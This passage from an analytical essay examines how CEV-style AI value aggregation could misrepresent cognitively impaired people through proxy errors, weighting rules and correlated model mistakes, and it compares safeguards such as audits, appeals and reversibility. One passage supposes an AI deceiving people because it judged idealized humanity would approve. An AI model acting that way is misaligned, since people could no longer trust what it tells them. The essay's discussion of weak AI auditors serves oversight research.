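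How accurate the proxies need to be depends on the weights. With equal weights, they must be right more than 81% of the time for A to win on average. With the tenfold weight, 53% is enough, because even weak evidence of the person's preference has a large effect when the AI knows how much the choice matters to them. But someone also has to measure how much it matters, and Baum warns that comparing the strength of different people's views is difficult. A proxy who underestimated that strength would move the result back towards the equal-weight column.

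Direct inclusion can also fail, because a weighting rule could bring back a capacity test without anyone calling it one. If the AI found the 20 people's wishes muddled and gave them half weight, B would win 496–494, even though the AI had read every wish correctly.

Goodwill and bad faith could also affect the result in this example. If the AI left the 20 out but six of B's supporters switched to A for their sake, A would win 491–489, though those six would need to know what the 20 wanted. If instead a single care company spoke for all 20 at the tenfold weight and preferred B, B would win 695–485.

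CEV looks for strong agreement rather than taking a simple vote, so with a split this close it would probably leave the question alone. But CEV would also combine estimates of what people want and how strongly they want it. Similar errors in those estimates could hide an objection that should have stopped the AI, or make people seem to agree when they do not.

### Independent mistakes and shared mistakes

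The proxy scores in the table are averages, and actual scores would vary by chance. With the tenfold weight, A wins if at least 11 of the 20 proxies choose it. If the proxies err independently, 10 or fewer choose A about 13% of the time, and B wins.

A larger population almost removes this risk. Among 100,000 people in the same proportions, 2,000 are impaired and A needs 1,051 of their proxies to win. On average 1,288 would choose A, and chance would usually move that number by only about 21 either way.

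Now suppose one AI model represents all 2,000 people. It has a 68% chance of reading all of them correctly and a 32% chance of misreading all of them. A loses 32% of the time, no matter how many people there are.

A real model would probably fall between these extremes. If r is the correlation between any two proxies' mistakes, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always err together, a standard formula gives the number of independent proxies that would be equally reliable as a group:

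effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 2,000 proxies with a correlation of only 0.1, the answer is about 10. Most of the benefit of scale has gone.

However, independent mistakes do not always favour the minority. With equal weights, 68% accuracy is too low for A to win on average. A larger population would then make A's defeat almost certain, because independent mistakes reduce the role of luck without making the proxies more accurate. A single shared model would at least give A a 68% chance of winning.

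Research on current models suggests that using several of them would add little independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when different companies had built them.

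The same researchers simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants to interview. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. Some of those applicants may have had weak résumés, so the models' agreement may not all have been error.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Neither study tested predictions of what a person wants, but their findings make it risky to treat models from three companies as independent sources.

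The source of a mistake determines whether more models would help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the chance that several models are all wrong about the same person. If each of five models learns from its own independent data and has a 32% chance of being wrong about someone, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.32⁵, or about 0.3%. Developers with only one set of data can sometimes get part of this benefit by training repeatedly with different random settings, but that does not work if the data contain nobody like the person. Models trained on such data can be accurate overall and still all fail the same small group. People who cannot answer surveys or write online are likely to be missing from the data.

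*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) offers some evidence on the other side. Language models stood in for real voters, using information about each person. In two-way American elections, the models matched the individual's vote 84.5% of the time. In a Swiss city's vote on how to spend part of its budget, with many projects to choose from, the average match was below 6%. But the winning projects matched much better than the individual ballots, especially under rules that let smaller groups of voters secure some of the projects they want.

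Many individual mistakes can therefore cancel out, to a degree that depends on the voting rule. This is less reassuring for the 20 people in the example. The Swiss voters had described their own priorities in surveys, and withholding their project preferences from the models reduced accuracy more than withholding any other kind of information.

### Comparing safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to drop the capacity test, which leaves officials no category of excluded people to widen. The ban on capacity tests must also cover how much weight each person's values get, or the AI could include everyone and then give less weight to the people a test would have excluded. Dropping the test does not make the AI more accurate at interpreting what those people want.

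Separating the carer from the spokesperson deals with conflicts of interest, as the proposal for independent voting aides tries to do. But carers often know the person best, and a project could keep their knowledge by treating them as witnesses. A mother would describe what her son reaches for and what upsets him, and someone else would judge what that implied about A and B.

Using several proxies for each person would help only if they worked independently. With five independent proxies, each 68% accurate, the majority would be right about 81% of the time. In the equal-weight example, that accuracy would bring A almost exactly level with B.

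Audits need to report results for small groups separately. If a model misread all 20 impaired people in a population of 1,000 and read everyone else correctly, it would be 98% accurate overall, and an auditor who saw only that figure would probably approve it. The auditor also needs evidence that doesn't come from the model or the carers, such as the person's own everyday choices. A second AI would be a weak auditor if it tended to miss the same things as the first.

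An appeal would have to let someone correct the AI's picture of one person without stopping the whole system. Yudkowsky's Last Judge cannot do this, since the judge can only approve or reject the whole outcome. His ban on steering is meant to stop programmers from taking over the world, but a narrow appeal need not give them that power. It could correct a fact, such as which of two homes a woman keeps trying to return to, and leave the AI to recalculate. Other people must be able to appeal on her behalf, because the people the AI misreads most badly may be the least able to complain. For people with no relatives or friends to do this, the project could review cases at random.

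Reversibility matters most when the other safeguards fail. When people's extrapolated wishes become too chaotic, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. The same rule could apply to individuals. If the AI could not tell what someone wanted, it could still relieve pain or offer choices, but it would not permanently alter that person's body or mind. The rule would need exceptions for emergencies, since some treatments work only if they start early.

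A majority could later vote these protections away. *Position* (2026), a critique of CEV, proposes that extrapolated wishes should not be able to override a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. Under CEV, an AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity approved of some well-meant deception, but the minimum standard would forbid this. The proposal does not mention disability, but designers could add a rule that no later vote may remove a living person from the extrapolation base.

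Yudkowsky's objection to programmers writing in their own list of rights has some force against a permanent rule. It has much less force against including everyone at the start, because, as Baum argues, the designers have to choose whose values to count. A capacity threshold would impose the designers' values too, and the people it excluded would have no say in changing it.
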